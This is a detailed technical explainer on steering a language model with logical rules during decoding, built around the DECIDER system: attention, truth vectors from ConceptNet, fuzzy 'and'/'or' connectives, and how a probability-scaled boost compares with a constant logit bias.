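# Steering a language model with logical rules while it writes: attention, required words and next-word probabilities

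## How a language model chooses its next word, and where a rule can act

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. To write, it picks one of those words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Controlled text generation is the name for methods that make the result meet a condition, such as a topic, a tone or a list of words that must appear. Some methods train the model further on suitable examples. Others put the condition into the request. A third kind leaves the model and the request unchanged and uses a separate program, which checks words against a logical rule while the model writes and changes some of the numbers used to choose the next word.

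Suppose a model must write one ordinary sentence containing the words "students", "enjoy" and "classroom", such as "The students enjoy learning in the classroom". A current chat model has little trouble with this when simply asked, but the task is small enough to follow number by number. It also shows the main difficulty, which is that the condition applies to the whole sentence while the model chooses one word at a time. After "The students enjoy", the word "camping" is good English but leads the sentence away from any classroom. The word "classroom" is required but makes no sense in that position, whereas "learning" makes room for it later, even though "learning" is not on the list.

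This example comes from *DECIDER* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system that steers a trained model in this way. The final version, *Decider* (2025), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*. The system has three parts. The base model is an ordinary language model, in the sentence task GPT-2-large, which OpenAI released in 2019. The rule checker, which the paper calls the logical reasoner, scores words between 0 and 1 on how far they satisfy a user-written rule. The decision function is a formula that combines those scores with the model's own probabilities. The psychological theory of a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, logical "System 2" inspired the design but provides no evidence for it.

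To see where such a checker can get a grip, one has to follow the base model through a single step.

### From text to attention

The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the GPT family, that vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries. OpenAI warns in its help page on altering token probabilities that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens. A rule about the word "classroom" may therefore have to cover several tokens.

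A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all of the systems that matter for rule-based steering use the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The paper's standard model had vectors of 512 numbers and six layers on the side that generates text. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which treats every position in the text separately, and an attention mechanism, which moves information between positions, so the word "students" can influence what follows "enjoy" only through attention.

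Attention relies on a function called softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For scores z₁ to zₙ, the share of item i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp is the exponential function and n is the number of items. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores count: adding the same number to all of them changes nothing.

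For attention, the model computes three further vectors from each token's current vector by multiplying it with matrices learned in training. The query stands for what the current position is matching against, the key is the label that other positions' queries meet, and the value is the content a position passes on. When the model processes token number t, it compares that token's query q with the key kⱼ of every token j up to and including t. The attention weight on token j is

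aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / (exp(q·k₁/√d) + … + exp(q·kₜ/√d))

and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

The dot product q·kⱼ multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores from growing as d increases. Without that, Vaswani and colleagues suspected, softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token and leave training with almost no signal to learn from. The usual compact form, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, stacks the queries, keys and values into the matrices Q, K and V and does the same calculation for all positions at once.

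Suppose that at "enjoy" the scaled scores are 0 for "The", 2 for "students" and 1 for "enjoy" itself (invented numbers). The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so two thirds of the mixture comes from the value of "students". A layer runs several such calculations side by side, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues' standard model had eight heads per layer. Because each head in each layer has its own weights, there is no single measure of how much attention a word receives.

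During training, a model that writes from left to right must not use later tokens, or it would copy the next token instead of learning to predict it. Vaswani and colleagues prevented this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get a weight of exactly zero and softmax divides all the weight among the other positions.

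At each step, the model needs the query of only the newest token, but it also needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It has already computed those keys and values, so programs store them in a key-value cache. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trading memory for speed. The cache holds entries only for tokens in the request or the text written so far. Until "classroom" appears in one of them, it has no key, and changing the attention weights on earlier tokens cannot give it one.

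### From scores to a word

After the last layer, the model multiplies the newest token's vector by one more matrix and obtains a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. Softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities. With only three candidates after "The students enjoy", and again with invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

| Candidate | Logit | Probability |
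|---|---|---|
| camping | 2 | 0.71 |
| learning | 1 | 0.26 |
| classroom | −1 | 0.04 |

(The column adds up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.)

The last step, called decoding, picks a token and takes place outside the neural network. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model continuing "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about a third of the time. Common variants of sampling restrict the draw to the most probable tokens, or use a setting called temperature to make the distribution flatter or sharper.

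Greedy choice can miss the most probable text, which matters a good deal for required words. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a less probable first token can lead to a more probable text. Suppose that after "The students" the model gives "sit" probability 0.6 and "enjoy" 0.4. The most probable next word has probability 0.3 after "sit" and 0.6 after "enjoy". Greedy choice picks "sit", and the two-word continuation has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Starting with "enjoy" would have given 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

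Beam search, the method DECIDER uses, reduces this risk. It keeps a fixed number of partial sentences, extends each with possible next tokens, and retains the best results. With two partial sentences, it would have kept both "sit" and "enjoy" and found the better continuation one step later. Because it still discards most possibilities, it does not guarantee the most likely text, as *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, points out (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Beam search is also useful for controlled generation, because a program can favour a partial sentence that already contains "students" over a slightly more probable one that does not.

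### Three places where a rule can act

At each step, the model produces attention weights over the tokens so far and probabilities over the vocabulary. Both are distributions over words, and a rule checker can score the same words. Xu and colleagues build on this because the inside of the network is hard to interpret, while a human rule can act on recognisable words. DECIDER adds a third distribution, over the target words (the words that the text has to contain or reflect), and applies its rule in three places.

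**Attention to earlier tokens.** While the model computes the word after "The students enjoy", the checker scores the words already written, and the decision function moves attention weight towards those that satisfy the rule. This changes the mixture of values that a layer passes on. It affects the next word only indirectly, because the remaining layers process the altered mixture first.

**Attention to target words.** DECIDER runs "students", "enjoy" and "classroom" through the model separately and stores their keys and values. At every step, the model compares the current query with these keys as well as those of the text so far. "Classroom" can therefore influence the sentence before it is written, when the cache for the text so far doesn't yet contain it. The checker also selects which target words should gain weight.

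**Next-token probabilities.** At the end of the step, the checker scores the entire vocabulary, and the decision function raises the logits of words that satisfy the rule. If the rule favours the target words and words related to them, "learning" and "classroom" become more likely and "camping" less likely. The changed logits pass through no further layers before the model chooses a word, so the immediate effect is easy to calculate, unlike the effect of either change to attention.

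### Nudges, bans, prompts and retraining

The simplest way to act on the next-token probabilities is to add a fixed amount to the logit of every favoured token. Adding 1.5 to the logits of "learning" and "classroom" in the table above changes the probabilities to 0.35 for "camping", 0.57 for "learning" and 0.08 for "classroom". The odds of each favoured word against "camping" grow by a factor of exp(1.5), about 4.5, whatever they were before. This is soft steering, which makes some continuations more likely without forbidding any, so "camping" remains possible.

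A hard mask sets the logit of each unwanted token to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability exactly zero. Attention uses the same method to hide later tokens. Masking "camping" leaves "learning" with a probability of 0.88 and "classroom" with 0.12. Softmax divides the freed probability among the remaining tokens in proportion to what they had, so the probability of "classroom" triples even though "The students enjoy classroom" is still poor English. The mask removes the tokens that the rule excludes, but it doesn't account for the quality of those that remain.

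Commercial services have offered a version of this for years. On the models that support it, OpenAI's logit_bias setting lets a developer attach a number between −100 and 100 to chosen tokens. In one of the company's examples, a bias of 5 encourages the word "microwave" after "To reheat the soup, use a". By the arithmetic above, 5 multiplies the odds by about 150. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't fully ban the word, because the model may capitalise it differently or build it from smaller pieces. The company also suggests a smaller positive value if the model repeats "microwave" too often. A fixed bias stays in force after the word has appeared. A rule checker runs again at every step, so its rule can apply only until the sentence contains the word.

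None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Retraining changes them and can build the desired behaviour into the model, but it takes data and computing power, and a new condition may require another round. A prompt, the text a user gives the model to work from, also leaves the weights unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin explain that it changes only the context and the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes from that context. A request for a sentence with "students", "enjoy" and "classroom" therefore works through the same attention mechanism as any other text, and how strongly it affects the output depends on what the model has learned. The user cannot set that strength directly, and Wang and colleagues note that small changes of wording can make a significant difference to performance. With a rule checker, someone chooses a number that sets how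 strongly the rule affects the output. A developer can use a prompt and a rule checker together.

Wang and colleagues sort the methods that work on a finished model into prompting, changes to the model's internal state, and decoding. DECIDER fits the last two categories because it changes both the model's attention and its next-token probabilities. A company can let outsiders adjust logits without revealing anything about the network, as OpenAI does, but redirecting attention requires running and modifying a copy of the model. Xu and colleagues used open models throughout.

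## Turning a logical rule into a score for every word

For each of DECIDER's three interventions, the rule checker takes a list of words and returns a truth vector containing each word's score.

Earlier methods for required words in effect used a checker that gave 1 to words on the user's list and 0 to all others. Xu and colleagues keep this as a special case but let the user write a more general condition, so a word can score above 0 without being on the list.

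### Predicates, variables and facts

The conditions are in first-order logic, which describes objects and the relations between them. Here the objects are words. A predicate is a function that takes one or more words and returns true or false. Eql(run, running) is true because DECIDER treats words with the same stem as equal. A variable such as x stands for any word, so one rule covers the entire vocabulary. Quantifiers apply a condition to a list, where ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every one". The connectives ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". A fact is a statement that the program treats as true, while a rule derives one statement from others.

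For the task of writing a sentence with required words, Xu and colleagues use this rule, which I'll call nothing fancier than the sentence rule:

R(x) :- ∃c ∈ C, ¬Y(c) ∧ Rel(x, c)

The sign :- comes from the programming language Prolog and means that the left side holds if the right side does. C is the list of target words. Y(c) is true if the text so far contains c. Rel(x, c) is true if x equals c or is linked to it in ConceptNet, a public graph of general knowledge. So a word qualifies if it is a target word the text hasn't used yet or is linked to one.

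After "The students enjoy", the only required word not yet used is "classroom". "Classroom" qualifies as the next word because it is the target, and "learning" qualifies because ConceptNet has a "used for" link between "learning" and "classroom". "Camping" doesn't qualify because it has no such link to "classroom".

The second task is conversation. The model has a persona, a few profile sentences such as "I have a big library at home", and must reply to another speaker in a way that fits it. The dialogue rule is:

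R(x) :- Pers(x) ∨ Common(x)

Common(x) :- (∃p ∈ P, Edge(x, p)) ∧ (∃u ∈ U, Edge(x, u))

P is the set of persona keywords, and U is the set of words in the other speaker's message. Pers(x) is true if x is a persona keyword, and Edge is true if ConceptNet links two words. A word therefore satisfies the rule if it is a persona keyword or if ConceptNet links it to both a persona keyword and a word in the message. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the other speaker asks about college, and "read", "book" and "school" connect "college" with the persona keyword "library".

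The dialogue rule gives every persona keyword the maximum score, even one that has nothing to do with the question. The scores also don't depend on the reply written so far, so they stay the same throughout the reply. For example, "library" keeps its score after the reply has mentioned it, whereas the sentence rule stops rewarding a target once it appears.

### From the rule to a truth vector

Before the model writes anything, a parser turns the rule into a tree. R(x) is the root, and the parser replaces each predicate with its definition until only basic ones such as Eql and Edge remain as leaves. It also replaces "there is" with a chain of "or". For the targets "students", "enjoy" and "classroom", the sentence rule becomes:

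[¬Y(students) ∧ Rel(x, students)] ∨ [¬Y(enjoy) ∧ Rel(x, enjoy)] ∨ [¬Y(classroom) ∧ Rel(x, classroom)]

"For every" would likewise become a chain of "and", though neither rule uses it. Each quantifier ranges over a finite list, so the expansion always ends and leaves a formula without quantifiers. First-order logic in general is much harder to handle because no program can decide every statement in it.

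One of the lists, the words written so far, is still empty when the parser runs. Y(c) compares c with this list, so the checker must either extend the branch for Y(c) as the text grows or record which targets have appeared.

At each step, the checker evaluates the leaves and combines the results upwards. A Prolog program could do this for only one word at a time, repeating the proof for tens of thousands of vocabulary entries. DECIDER instead gives every predicate a version that works on a vector with one place for each entry. The vector starts with a 1 in every place, and each predicate filters it.

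For links, the program uses a matrix E with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. To find all the words with a link to "classroom", it takes the "classroom" column and multiplies it, entry by entry, with the starting vector. Take a vocabulary of only four words, in the order "classroom", "learning", "camping", "students", and suppose that the only link is the one between "learning" and "classroom":

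- Edge(x, classroom) gives (0, 1, 0, 0).
- Eql(x, classroom) gives (1, 0, 0, 0).
- Joining the two with "or" gives (1, 1, 0, 0).

"Classroom" has not appeared yet, so its branch keeps these values. "Students" and "enjoy" have appeared, so their branches should contribute only zeros. The truth vector is then (1, 1, 0, 0), which favours "classroom" and "learning".

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so a full matrix of word pairs would have about 2.5 billion cells and take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per cell. Most pairs have no link, so DECIDER uses a sparse matrix, which stores only the nonzero cells.

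### Where the links come from

ConceptNet stores each link as a triple of a head concept, a relation and a tail concept. Xu and colleagues split both concepts into words, reduce the words to their dictionary forms, and remove very common or blacklisted words. They then enter the link in the matrix in both directions.

This discards the link's direction and the kind of relation. ConceptNet also records opposites, and the cleaning steps that Xu and colleagues list do not separate them from other links. This hardly matters for a sentence about a classroom, because opposites usually belong to the same topic. But a link from "happy" to "sad" would undermine a rule meant to keep a text cheerful.

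The matrix can hold hard or soft facts. With hard facts, every link has the value 1, so "learning" scores as high as "classroom". With soft facts, DECIDER's default, each link has a weight between 0 and 1, so "learning" might score 0.4 while "classroom" still scores 1 because it is the target word. This lets the checker rank a required word above its neighbours. Soft facts also gave better results in DECIDER's experiments.

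It is less clear what the weight measures, because Xu and colleagues describe it in one place as the strength of an individual link and in another as a rescaled weight for the relation. If the weight belongs to the relation, all "used for" links count equally, however close the connection.

Some of the links are wrong. ConceptNet's maintainer filtered out unwanted links for version 5.8, but could check the result by hand only in English, and only in part, and asked users to report other links that should be removed. The filtering did not significantly change ConceptNet's results on semantic benchmarks, but an average over many words can hide a bad link that matters a great deal for one rule.

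A missing link does less damage here than it would if the rule banned unlinked words. If ConceptNet had no link between "classroom" and "learning", the rule would give "learning" no support, but the model could still choose it. A false link, however, would make the rule support a wrong word.

### Words, stems and tokens

The logical rules apply to words, but the model generates tokens, and some words consist of several tokens. Xu and colleagues do not explain how DECIDER handles these words, and the problem has no simple solution.

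One test persona includes the sentence "I am an avid kayaker". Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "kayaker" into "kay" and "aker". The truth vector then has no entry for the whole word. If the checker gives the word's score to "kay", it also supports every other word that begins with that piece. If it gives the score to "aker" as well, it supports that piece even where "kay" does not come before it. A correct version would have to track which word the model has begun, support "aker" only as its continuation, and count the word as used only after the last piece.

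DECIDER groups words with the same stem and treats them as equal, because when the target is "run", the text may need "ran" or "running". The groups have to include irregular forms, since cutting off endings would not be enough to connect "ran" with "run".

Grouping words by stem can treat words with different meanings as the same, because they can share a spelling. In one test case, the targets were "ball", "hit", "practice" and "stand". The human-written sentence described a man standing at the side of the court, while NeuroLogic, a rival method, produced one about a girl who "hits a ball in the stands". A check by stem counts both "standing" and "stands" as "stand", although the first is a verb here and the second refers to seating.

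Reducing concepts to dictionary forms may also move a link from "learning" to "learn". The link then has no effect on the token "learning" unless the program copies the link back to the other forms.

### "Or", "not" and two kinds of "and"

Once truth values can lie between 0 and 1, the connectives need arithmetic. Xu and colleagues define "or", "not" and two versions of "and", which are called strict and averaging below:

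| Connective | Formula | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0.7, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 |
| not a | 1 − a | 0 | 0.3 |
| strict "and" | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0 | 0.3 |
| averaging "and" | (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

"Or", "not" and the strict "and" come from the many-valued logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. With values of only 0 and 1, they agree with ordinary logic. Probability gives a way to understand the values in between. If one event has probability 0.7 and another 0.6, the chance of both is at least 0.3, which is what the strict "and" returns. The capped sum for "or" is likewise the highest possible chance that at least one of them happens. (Truth values are not probabilities, so this is only an aid to reading the formulas.)

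The averaging "and" does not belong to this family because it returns 0.5 when one statement is true and the other false, where ordinary logic returns 0. This gives a half-met condition partial credit, which distinguishes it from one that is not met at all.

DECIDER took these formulas from earlier work. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Foulds, Kumar and Getoor for the two versions of "and". The same set of formulas appears in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016), a paper on training networks to follow rules. The strict "and" is also standard in probabilistic soft logic, a framework for reasoning with uncertain statements. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) describes that choice as "semi-heuristic" and gives a theoretical explanation that leads to a wider family of possible operations.

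The capped sum can also score a word with only weak links as high as a target. For example, a word with links of 0.3 to each of four unused targets reaches 1.2, which the cap reduces to 1. This may be useful, since a word connected with all four could help to build a scene around them, but it also favours general words that have links to almost everything. Taking the largest value instead of the sum would give the word in this example a score of 0.3.

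### Why the choice of "and" matters

Xu and colleagues define a strict "and", but both rules, as printed, use only the averaging version, which has severe consequences for the sentence rule.

If none of four targets has been used and a word is unrelated to all of them, then for each target "not yet used" has the value 1 and "related" has the value 0, which average to 0.5. The rule then joins the four results with "or", which adds them to get 2 and caps the total at 1. The unrelated word therefore gets the full score, as does every other word in the vocabulary. With the strict "and", each target contributes max(1 + 0 − 1, 0) = 0, so the word correctly scores 0.

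Two unused targets are enough to produce this result, because 0.5 + 0.5 reaches the cap. Soft links don't help, because they can only raise an unused target's value, which is already at least 0.5.

The scores begin to differ when a single target is left, but they are still wrong. After "The students enjoy", with the link between "learning" and "classroom" again the only one, the two versions give:

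| Candidate | Strict "and" | Averaging "and" |
|---|---|---|
| classroom | 1 | 1 |
| learning | 1 | 1 |
| camping | 0 | 0.5 |
| students | 0 | 1 |

"Students" gets 0.5 for being a target, even though the text already contains it, and another 0.5 because "classroom" is still missing. Repeating "students" therefore scores the same as writing "classroom". Once the text contains all the targets, an unrelated word's score drops to 0, but each target still scores at least 0.5.

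The fault comes from combining averaging with the capped sum. If "there is" took the largest value instead, unrelated words would score 0.5 and the wanted words 1, so the checker would at least rank them correctly.

All this follows from the formulas in the July 2024 version of the paper, but the program may have computed the scores differently. That version links to no code that would settle the question, and Xu and colleagues revised the paper again in May 2025. Two details suggest that the program did something else. In the paper's own illustration, "camping" fails the rule, which fits the strict "and". Xu and colleagues also describe the strict "and" as a selection operator, which returns the second value when the first is 1 and returns 0 when the first is 0, as "not yet used and related" requires. The simplest explanation would be a wrong symbol in the printed rule.

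Their experiments offer weaker evidence. Soft and hard links produced clearly different results, but under the printed formulas both would give every word a score of 1 until fewer than two targets remained. A difference could then arise only late in the sentence, which is possible, so the results do not rule out the averaging version.

For the dialogue rule, averaging makes more sense. The strict "and" can be too severe with soft links. If a word's link to each side has a weight of 0.4, the strict "and" returns 0, while the average is 0.4. With hard links, the strict "and" is closer to the meaning of "common interests". It gives 0 to a word linked to the persona but not to the other speaker's message, while averaging gives that word 0.5. Both methods give 1 to a word linked to both. Someone writing a rule therefore has to choose its connective and test it on words that ought to fail.

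When the averaging "and" joins more than two statements in pairs, the result also depends on their order, because the last statement always counts for half the result. Suppose three statements are true and one is false. If the false one comes last, the successive results are 1, 1 and 0.5. If it comes first, they are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Hu and colleagues avoid this by adding all the values and dividing once by their number, which gives 0.75 in any order. DECIDER's proof procedure collects the values of all the branches in a list before it applies the connective, so a program could average them the same way, but the printed formula covers only two values. The strict "and" and the capped "or" give the same result in any order.

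Rewriting a rule in a logically equivalent form can also change its score. In ordinary logic, "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)". The two forms still get the same score with the strict "and", but with the averaging "and", the first scores 1 and the second 0.5 when a is true and b is false.

### What the checker costs

Xu and colleagues argue, without reporting timings, that the checker adds no time to beam search. They reason that the rules contain few parts, so scoring one word takes a roughly constant number of operations, and that a graphics processor scores all the words in parallel.

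The checker adds little computation, even when all its parallel operations are counted. With four targets, the sentence rule needs perhaps 24 simple operations per vocabulary entry, or roughly 1.2 million for the whole vocabulary. GPT-2-large has 774 million parameters and uses about two operations for each of them per token, or about 1.5 billion in total. The checker therefore adds less than a tenth of one percent. Beam search with 20 partial sentences, the setting for this task, multiplies both figures by 20, because each partial sentence has its own list of used targets.

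Arithmetic is only part of the running time. A graphics processor takes time to start each operation, however small, and walking through a tree creates many small operations. Xu and colleagues' analysis also covers only the scores for the next token, while DECIDER also changes attention weights inside the network and has to run the target words through the model once. How much all this slows generation has to be measured.

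A program could reduce the checker's computation further by computing each target's vector only once, because the words related to a target such as "classroom" do not change while the model writes. At each step, it would then only need to add the vectors of the unused targets and cap the result. For the dialogue rule, it could compute the scores for the vocabulary once per reply.

The claim that each word takes a constant amount of computation depends on short rules and short lists. Each additional target adds a branch to the tree. If the checker compares every target with the whole text at each step, the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. This is harmless for sentences of about 13 words, the average in this task, and keeping a record of used targets avoids the problem in longer texts. Nested quantifiers are a bigger concern. Suppose a rule accepts x if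 some word y in the vocabulary has links to both x and a target. Checking every pair would require about 2.5 billion comparisons per step, more than the language model's own arithmetic. The sparse matrix would limit the checks to links that exist, but the number of checks would then depend on how densely ConceptNet connects the words.

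## Raising the probability of words that satisfy the rule

When the checker has scored the vocabulary, each word has two numbers: a probability P from the base model and a truth value I. The decision function turns them into a new probability:

new P = softmax(log P + α·I·P)

The strength α is a positive number that the user chooses. Xu and colleagues write the first term as the logit instead of log P, but the two differ by the same amount for every word, so the probabilities after softmax are the same. The second term is the boost. DECIDER also applies the formula to both kinds of attention, so it needs three values of α. Xu and colleagues set them to 12, 24 and 24 for the sentence task and to 12, 24 and 48 for conversation, but do not say which value belongs to which distribution. The examples below use 24.

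### How much a word gains

Since exp(log P) is just P, the formula multiplies each word's probability by exp(α·I·P) and then divides all the results by their sum Z:

new Pᵢ = Pᵢ·exp(α·Iᵢ·Pᵢ) / Z

A word that fails the rule has I = 0, so its multiplier is 1. For other words, the boost can't exceed α, because neither I nor P exceeds 1, and it approaches α only if P is already near 1. With α = 24 and I = 1, a word with probability 0.1 gets a boost of 2.4, which multiplies its weight by 11. At a probability of 0.01 the multiplier is 1.27, and at 0.001 it is 1.02.

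Suppose a sentence must contain "students" and "classroom", and the text so far is "The students". The model gives "learn" a probability of 0.10 and "classroom" 0.01 (invented numbers), and both satisfy the rule. The other 0.89 belongs to words that don't, and it makes no difference how they share it. The formula raises the weight of "learn" to 0.10 × 11.02 = 1.10 and that of "classroom" to 0.01 × 1.27 = 0.013, while the other words keep 0.89. The sum Z is about 2.005. Dividing by it gives the third column below, and the last column shows a constant bias, which adds the same 2.4 to the logit of both favoured words:

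| Word | Before | Probability-scaled boost, α = 24 | Constant bias of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| learn | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| classroom | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| all others | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The two methods have almost the same effect on "learn". But the constant bias makes "classroom", the word the sentence has to contain, five times as likely, while DECIDER's formula cuts its probability by more than a third. Under DECIDER's formula, "classroom" does become slightly more likely relative to the words that fail the rule. Its own probability still falls because a word's probability rises only if its multiplier is larger than Z, and "learn" has raised Z to 2. In this example, any favoured word with an initial probability below about 0.029 becomes less likely.

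Xu and colleagues chose the scaling so that a word the model gives a low probability gets no large boost merely for fitting the rule. That is reasonable here, since "classroom" would not fit directly after "students". But the formula treats a word that would come too early the same as one to which the model will never give a high probability. DECIDER's beam search partly compensates by reserving places for required words.

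Soft links also help. If "learn" has a truth value of 0.4 because it is only a neighbour of the target, its boost drops to 0.96 and its new probability to 0.22. Z is then 1.16, and the probability of "classroom" rises from 0.010 to 0.011. This may be one reason why soft facts worked better than hard ones in DECIDER's experiments.

### A boost that works like a switch

With a single favoured word, the difference between the two methods is easier to see:

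| Probability before | Scaled boost, α = 24 | Constant bias of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The scaled boost barely changes the probability of a word at 0.01 but makes a word at 0.20 almost certain, so it is gentle only with unlikely words. In the earlier example with "camping", "learning" and "classroom", α = 24 would raise the probability of "learning" from 0.26 to 0.99.

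This steepness makes the result depend on how the model divides its probability among tokens. If the 0.10 for "learn" were split between "learn" and "study", with 0.05 each, each would get a boost of only 1.2, and together they would reach 0.27 instead of 0.55. A constant bias would give the same total either way. The same problem affects a word that can begin with several different tokens.

A rule that every word satisfies ought to have no effect, since it doesn't favor any word over another. A constant bias has no effect in this case because it raises all logits equally, but DECIDER's formula raises the logits of likely words more than those of unlikely ones. If two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and both satisfy the rule, their logits rise by 14.4 and 9.6, and the first word's probability becomes 0.995. The order of the words never changes, so greedy decoding would pick the same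 word. Sampling would lose nearly all its variety, and beam search, which multiplies probabilities over several steps, could produce a different sentence.

This matters for the printed version of the sentence rule, whose averaging "and" gives every word a score of 1 as long as two targets are missing. A checker with this fault would provide no information about the targets, but the text would still change. Testers should therefore compare the system with both the unmodified model and a run in which every truth value is 1.

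### The smallest change that satisfies the rule

The constant bias changes the model's distribution as little as possible for a given level of rule satisfaction. The scaled boost lacks this justification, although it looks less crude.

"As little as possible" needs a measure. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for a new distribution Q and the model's distribution P is

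KL(Q‖P) = Q₁·log(Q₁/P₁) + Q₂·log(Q₂/P₂) + …

with one term per word. It is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise, and it becomes large when Q relies on words that P considered very unlikely. The expected rule satisfaction under Q is the average truth value of the next word, Q₁I₁ + Q₂I₂ + …. With hard truth values, this is simply the probability that the next word satisfies the rule.

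The task is to find the Q with the smallest KL divergence among all distributions whose expected satisfaction equals a chosen level s. The method of Lagrange multipliers introduces one number for each condition, λ for the satisfaction level and μ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, every word must meet

log(Qᵢ/Pᵢ) + 1 − λ·Iᵢ − μ = 0

Solving for Qᵢ gives Pᵢ·exp(λ·Iᵢ) times a factor that is the same for all words. In other words,

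Q = softmax(log P + λ·I)

which is the constant bias. KL divergence is convex in Q, so this is the minimum and not some other stationary point. With hard truth values, if the favoured words start with a total probability p, the required bias is

λ = log[ s·(1 − p) / (p·(1 − s)) ]

In the example, p is 0.11. A bias of 2.1 raises it to 0.5, a bias of 4.3 to 0.9, and a bias of 6.7 to 0.99. Raising it to exactly 1 would require an infinite bias, which is the hard mask.

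DECIDER's formula raises the combined probability of the two favoured words to 0.556, with a KL divergence of 0.625 from the original distribution. A constant bias of 2.32 reaches the same probability with a slightly lower divergence of 0.592, and the whole difference comes from leaving the two words' relative odds unchanged. "Learn" was originally 10 times as likely as "classroom". Any constant bias preserves that ratio, while DECIDER's formula raises it to 87.

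DECIDER's formula also makes the smallest change to the model's probabilities, but for a different goal, which is to raise the average of truth value times original probability. Replacing Iᵢ with Iᵢ·Pᵢ in the derivation produces the formula exactly, with α in place of λ. This favors words that both satisfy the rule and were already likely. That is probably sensible for a loose condition such as "stay near this topic", since many words satisfy it and the model can pick the natural ones. It is the wrong goal for a required word with no substitute, because the formula boosts that word least when the model finds it unlikely, which is when it most needs a boost.

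Scaling the boost plausibly improves fluency, but the gain has not been measured. Xu and colleagues switched off each of the three interventions in turn and compared soft with hard links, but they didn't replace the scaled boost with a constant one of similar strength. The KL argument doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns a single next word, and the smallest change in probabilities at one step may not lead to the best finished sentence.

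### The same formula in training

The derivation is older than DECIDER. Hu and colleagues used it in 2016 to build a rule-following "teacher" for the network they were training. They did not fix a level of satisfaction. Instead they charged a price for falling short of it, so that the teacher's distribution q minimises the KL divergence from the network's distribution p plus C·λ times the expected violation. Here λ is the user's confidence in a rule, C sets the overall strength, and r is the rule's truth value. The solution is

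q ∝ p·exp(−C·λ·(1 − r))

where ∝ means "proportional to". With a single rule, the part exp(−C·λ) is the same for every option and cancels out, which leaves p·exp(C·λ·r). This is a constant bias of size C·λ. Infinite confidence turns it into a hard mask, and Hu and colleagues used that for conditions that must never fail.

One of their rules covers sentences of the form "A but B", such as a review that praises the acting but calls the film dull. The sentiment of the whole sentence should match that of B. If the network rates B 90% positive, the averaging "and" gives the label "positive" a truth value of 0.95 and "negative" 0.55. With their settings, C = 6 and λ = 1, the bias in favour of "positive" is then 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. The strict "and" would have given 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the bias to 4.8, so the choice of connective affects how strongly a rule favours an option as well as which options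 it favours.

Hu and colleagues trained the network to imitate the teacher, and rebuilt the teacher as the network improved. On a standard set of film-review sentences, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.8% for the trained network and to 89.3% for the teacher. They also tried applying the rule only once, to a network that had finished its ordinary training, which is the closest match to steering a finished model. Accuracy then reached 87.9%, a third of the teacher's gain. These networks were small classifiers, not text generators, but the comparison gives some idea of how much smaller the gain is when a rule can only adjust the output.

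### Similar words instead of linked words

Keyword2Text applies a constant bias to text generation, with a different source of scores. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, replaced the rule and the knowledge graph with word embeddings, vectors that place words with similar uses close together. For a word y and a keyword w, the method computes

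new score of y = log P(y) + λ·max(0, cos(y, w))

where cos(y, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 for the keyword itself, somewhere in between for related words, and zero or less for unrelated ones. With several keywords, the method uses the similarity to the closest keyword that has not yet appeared. The similarity thus plays the part of a soft truth value. Unlike ConceptNet, embeddings provide a score for any pair of words in their vocabulary, but nobody can look up why two words are close, and the method has no language for conditions such as "linked to both the persona and the question".

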